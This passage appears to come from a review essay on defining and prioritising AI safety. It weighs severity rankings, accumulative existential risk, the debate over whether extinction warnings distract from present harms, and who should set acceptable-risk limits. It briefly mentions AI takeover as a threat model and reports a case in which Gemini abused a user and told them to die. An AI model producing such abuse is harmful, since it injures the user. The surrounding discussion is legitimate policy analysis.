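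The virus can still rank first when its probability is uncertain. Suppose an official considers the three probabilities in the table equally likely. Her average is (0.01 + 0.001 + 0.0001)/3 = 0.0037, which means 7,400 expected deaths a year, nearly four times the toll from medical advice. Most of that comes from the highest estimate. If she is instead 90% sure of the lowest probability and divides the rest equally between the other two, the expected toll falls to 1,280 and the medical advice ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on how likely she considers the highest estimate. A per-incident threshold avoids this problem only because it excludes the medical advice altogether.

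### Small harms that could add up to collapse

Ranking by severity also assumes that people can recognise in advance which harms are severe. Most accounts of existential risk from AI describe a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" route, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where many minor emissions add up to a large effect.

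Her example is set in 2040, when fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch almost everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage. For instance, a government that nobody believes will struggle to organise people during a blackout.

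Harms that are not catastrophic themselves could still raise the risk of catastrophe by making a society less able to recover from shocks. As an invented example, suppose a major shock, such as a war or a pandemic, comes once every 50 years on average, and a healthy society has a 1-in-10,000 chance of never recovering from it. The yearly risk of permanent collapse is then 1 in 500,000. If years of distrust and unemployment raise the chance of not recovering to 1 in 100, the yearly risk becomes 1 in 5,000, which is a hundred times higher.

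*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that AI's present harms could magnify existential risks from other sources. It suggests estimating how likely the different routes are. The accumulative hypothesis is hard to test without such estimates. Kasirzadeh does not try to determine where the critical thresholds lie, and societies have recovered from propaganda, mass unemployment and sabotage before.

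Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the hypothesis doesn't make every social harm a matter of survival. It also keeps severity as the final measure. A wrongly refused loan would matter because it might contribute to a collapse, which is not why the person who needed the loan cares. But if the hypothesis is even partly right, it is a strong objection to laws that address one incident at a time, since they would not address the process as a whole.

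### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics, including *Nature* in a 2023 editorial, think that putting extinction risk first does damage by drawing attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article from the week after the editorial that called extinction "a purely hypothetical risk".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the objection into two steps. Talk of extinction must have some effect, such as attracting investment in AI or making technology executives more prominent, and that effect must then distract from present harms. Either step can fail. For example, investment may have risen because ChatGPT impressed people, and the fear of extinction may have come afterwards. But the paper accepts that executives could distract from present harms by opposing regulation and recommending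 self-regulation instead. Very abstract warnings that explicitly play down current harms could also distract from them.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about catastrophic risk change what the public worries about. They ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

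In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised the ratings for immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the second experiment, people who read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result was just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

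This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. A reader can worry more about both kinds of danger at once, but a minister with time for one bill or a charity with one grant has to choose between them.

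The institutional evidence is mixed. California's legislature passed laws on catastrophic risk and on companion chatbots in the same year. The British institute promised to test for bias and later dropped the subject, but probably more because of politics than because of talk of extinction. Researchers could compare how funders and parliaments divided their money and time before and after the statement of May 2023, but they would have trouble separating the statement's effect from that of ChatGPT, which had come out six months earlier.

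### All harms on their merits

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever the kind or severity of the harm. They call this the Safety Conception and reject two narrower definitions, one limited to catastrophes from future systems and the other to the methods of safety engineering.

One argument against organising safety work by severity is that mild and severe harms often have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. Many central research topics, such as working out how a model reaches its answers, concern today's systems and apply to harms of any size. If only work on future catastrophes counted as safety research, two teams could run the same experiment and only the team that added a claim about future systems would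 qualify.

The Safety Conception still excludes some work. A philosopher who asks whether a company has legitimate power over its users is not necessarily trying to reduce harm, and neither is an engineer who designs new forms of political representation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's practical argument compares three imaginary research communities. The first chooses projects and expert advisers according to how much harm they are likely to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the first community would reduce harm most. In response to the worry that it would neglect catastrophes, they say it would still put work on them first, but only if that work prevented the most harm. They suspect that such work does not prevent more harm than other work, though they offer no estimates.

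It makes sense to judge projects by their results, because two equal risks may not be equally easy to reduce. Suppose $100 million could either prevent a tenth of the 2,000 yearly deaths from medical advice or halve the chance of the virus. The first option saves 200 lives a year and the second saves an expected 1,000, so the money should go to preventing the virus. If the same money could prevent most of the deaths from medical advice, it should go there instead.

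However, the unrestricted community wins the comparison almost by definition, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that it ranks projects by how much harm they prevent. Real researchers don't know in advance how much harm a project will prevent, and they compete for money and jobs. A field with a broad name might drift towards harms that are easy to measure or popular with funders. A narrower field might protect work on an unlikely disaster when that work would otherwise always lose out to other projects.

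Their concrete proposals depend less on this comparison. They want companies to stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams. They also want researchers on both kinds of harm to publish in the same places, which studies of co-authorship suggest they do too little. Someone could accept both proposals and still want a few people to work only on extinction risk.

### Physical and psychological harm only

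Fearnley and colleagues would count psychological harm as a safety matter but leave systemic harms, such as discrimination and damage to democracy, to the field of AI ethics. Their main reason is that engineers must be able to identify a risk, estimate it and decide whether it is acceptable in order to manage it. Damage to a democracy builds up over years, depends on politics and economics as well as AI, and can't be assessed from a model's answers. Psychological harm, by contrast, happens to particular people, and clinicians have ways to measure it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 also provides a legal precedent by defining harm as "physical or psychological".

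They show how an existing engineering method could handle this with a "bow-tie" diagram. In one case they describe, a user asked Google's Gemini about households led by grandparents, and it replied with abuse and told the user to die. An engineer would put such toxic output in the centre of the diagram, its causes (such as poor monitoring) on the left and its psychological effects on the right, then add barriers on both sides. More testing could make the abuse less likely, and limiting how much someone can use the chatbot could reduce the damage.

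Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm broadly enough to include frustration and sadness. Under their proposal, a system is unsafe only if the risk of harm is unacceptable, so an irritating chatbot can still be safe. Engineers have long distinguished harm from intolerable risk in this way, and the distinction answers the worry that counting mild harms would make everything unsafe.

The line between psychological and systemic harm is harder to defend. Fearnley and colleagues mention automated systems that refused care to families in need, accused people of debts they didn't have or led the police to arrest innocent people. They suppose that the victims suffered psychologically. If so, a discriminatory benefits system is a safety problem, but only because it distresses people. A family that never learned why it lost its benefits might be less distressed by the discrimination, though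 the injustice would be the same.

Limiting safety to physical and psychological harm does not ensure that engineers can measure the risks it covers. Extinction still qualifies, as physical harm to everyone, and it is at least as hard to estimate as damage to a democracy.

### Narrower words for narrower worries

Another option is to stop using one phrase for so many problems. After the Bletchley summit, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that the summit's declaration stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and ensuring that banks' AI systems lend fairly are different problems and so need different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on existential risk, recommended naming the specific concern, so that people worried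 about deepfakes would talk about deepfakes.

Albergotti compares AI safety with the work of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers from physical harm. Nobody expects OSHA to also prevent discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. He also argues that if the same officials deal with biological weapons and the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures, they could lose political support for the work on weapons because of a dispute about the pictures.

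Later events partly support this. A year after his article, NIST removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" together from the terms it sent to outside researchers, which suggests that officials associated the two. Britain's institute, by contrast, stopped working on bias but kept its work on weapons and loss of control. More careful language might not have saved the American programme, though, because researchers can't stop politicians from treating their subjects as one.

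Nelson disputes that a broad definition of safety has to be partisan. She mentions young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers as safety issues with some support from both American parties. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers on bias were broadening the word "safety" to undermine efforts to prevent extinction. He offered no evidence for this, and in Nelson's version of the history those researchers had a more innocent motive.

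Precise terms are better in a research paper. Fearnley and Habli point out that in government, the choice of words also affects who gets money and influence. OSHA can leave discrimination alone because the US has a separate Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Likewise, a narrow AI safety institute makes sense only if some other body has the staff and the access to models to deal with what it leaves out.

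### Who should set the limit

Khlaaf and Myers West object mainly to AI companies deciding how much risk is acceptable. They rely on Starr's view that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and public institutions should decide whether to accept it. Companies now do both for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies use a supposed arms race with China and speculative existential risks to justify weaker standards, especially for military systems.

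They contrast the companies' promises with safety integrity levels, a scale engineers use for protective equipment. The lowest level allows equipment to fail between 1% and 10% of the times people need it, so the warehouse gate that may fail one time in twenty would qualify. The highest level allows at most 0.01%. An AI company's promise that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" has no such figure, which makes it hard to verify.

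In "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a 2023 article in *Science*, Nelson and the philosopher Seth Lazar also objected to letting the industry define safety. They argue, in a passage quoted by Fearnley and Habli, that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy from people who use technology for power and profit. Khlaaf and Myers West instead want to return to the engineers' narrower concern with lives, the environment and critical assets. Both pairs therefore agree that the public should have more say, but they would probably ask it different questions.

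Khlaaf and Myers West concede that public deliberation on such limits can take years or decades to reach agreement, while OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cybersecurity in about seven months. The public might also disagree with these critics, who consider existential risk speculative, and decide that even a small chance of extinction is intolerable.

Elected legislatures have set some numbers, including California's 50 casualties and $1 billion. These define how severe a harm must be but not what likelihood is acceptable, so the most important part of Starr's question remains unanswered. A legislature could start with a provisional limit on likelihood for one well-defined use, such as AI that controls part of a power grid, and revise it as evidence comes in. Setting a limit for a general-purpose chatbot would be much harder, because engineers assess safety for a particular use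 and people use chatbots for almost everything.

### Type first, then severity

Many organisations already organise safety work by both type and severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides risks by type and sets High and Critical levels within each, and the EU's code of practice names four risks that companies must rate by severity and likelihood. The type of a risk determines which experts to consult and which safeguards might work, and its severity determines how much protection it needs.

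*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for AI agents, explains why classifying harms by type is not enough. Suppose an agent puts a patient's medical records in an email. Somebody can delete the email while it is still a draft, but nobody can take it back once the agent has sent it to the patient's employer. Both cases are privacy harms, and a test that records only whether the agent completed a harmful task might score them the same.

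Organising safety work by type of harm still requires someone to choose the types. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, write that no agreed list of harms exists and that people rarely define harm precisely. Companies disagree even about severe harms. For example, manipulation is on Google DeepMind's list but not on OpenAI's. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises the same problem for safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a system is acceptably safe. Before regulators can judge safety cases for frontier AI, someone must decide which hazards the cases have to cover.

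Even within one type of harm, severity depends on several features. Khan and Prithula include reversibility and duration among them. A leak that permanently exposes 10,000 people's medical records could therefore be worse than an outage that locks a million people out of their records for a day, but a scheme that counts only the people affected would rank the outage as worse.

Severity levels also don't match across types of harm. In the passages that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes, OpenAI's description of Critical biological risk mentions millions of deaths, while its description for self-improvement gives no number of victims. A company with one spare research team can't use the label "Critical" to decide which of the two risks needs that team more.

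Sorting by type makes combined effects especially easy to miss. A model could stay below the top level for cyberattacks, manipulation and job losses and still weaken a society in all three ways. Kasirzadeh worries about this route. Assessors could add a category for combined effects, but they would have to estimate how much a cyberattack worsens distrust and how much distrust slows recovery from the next attack.
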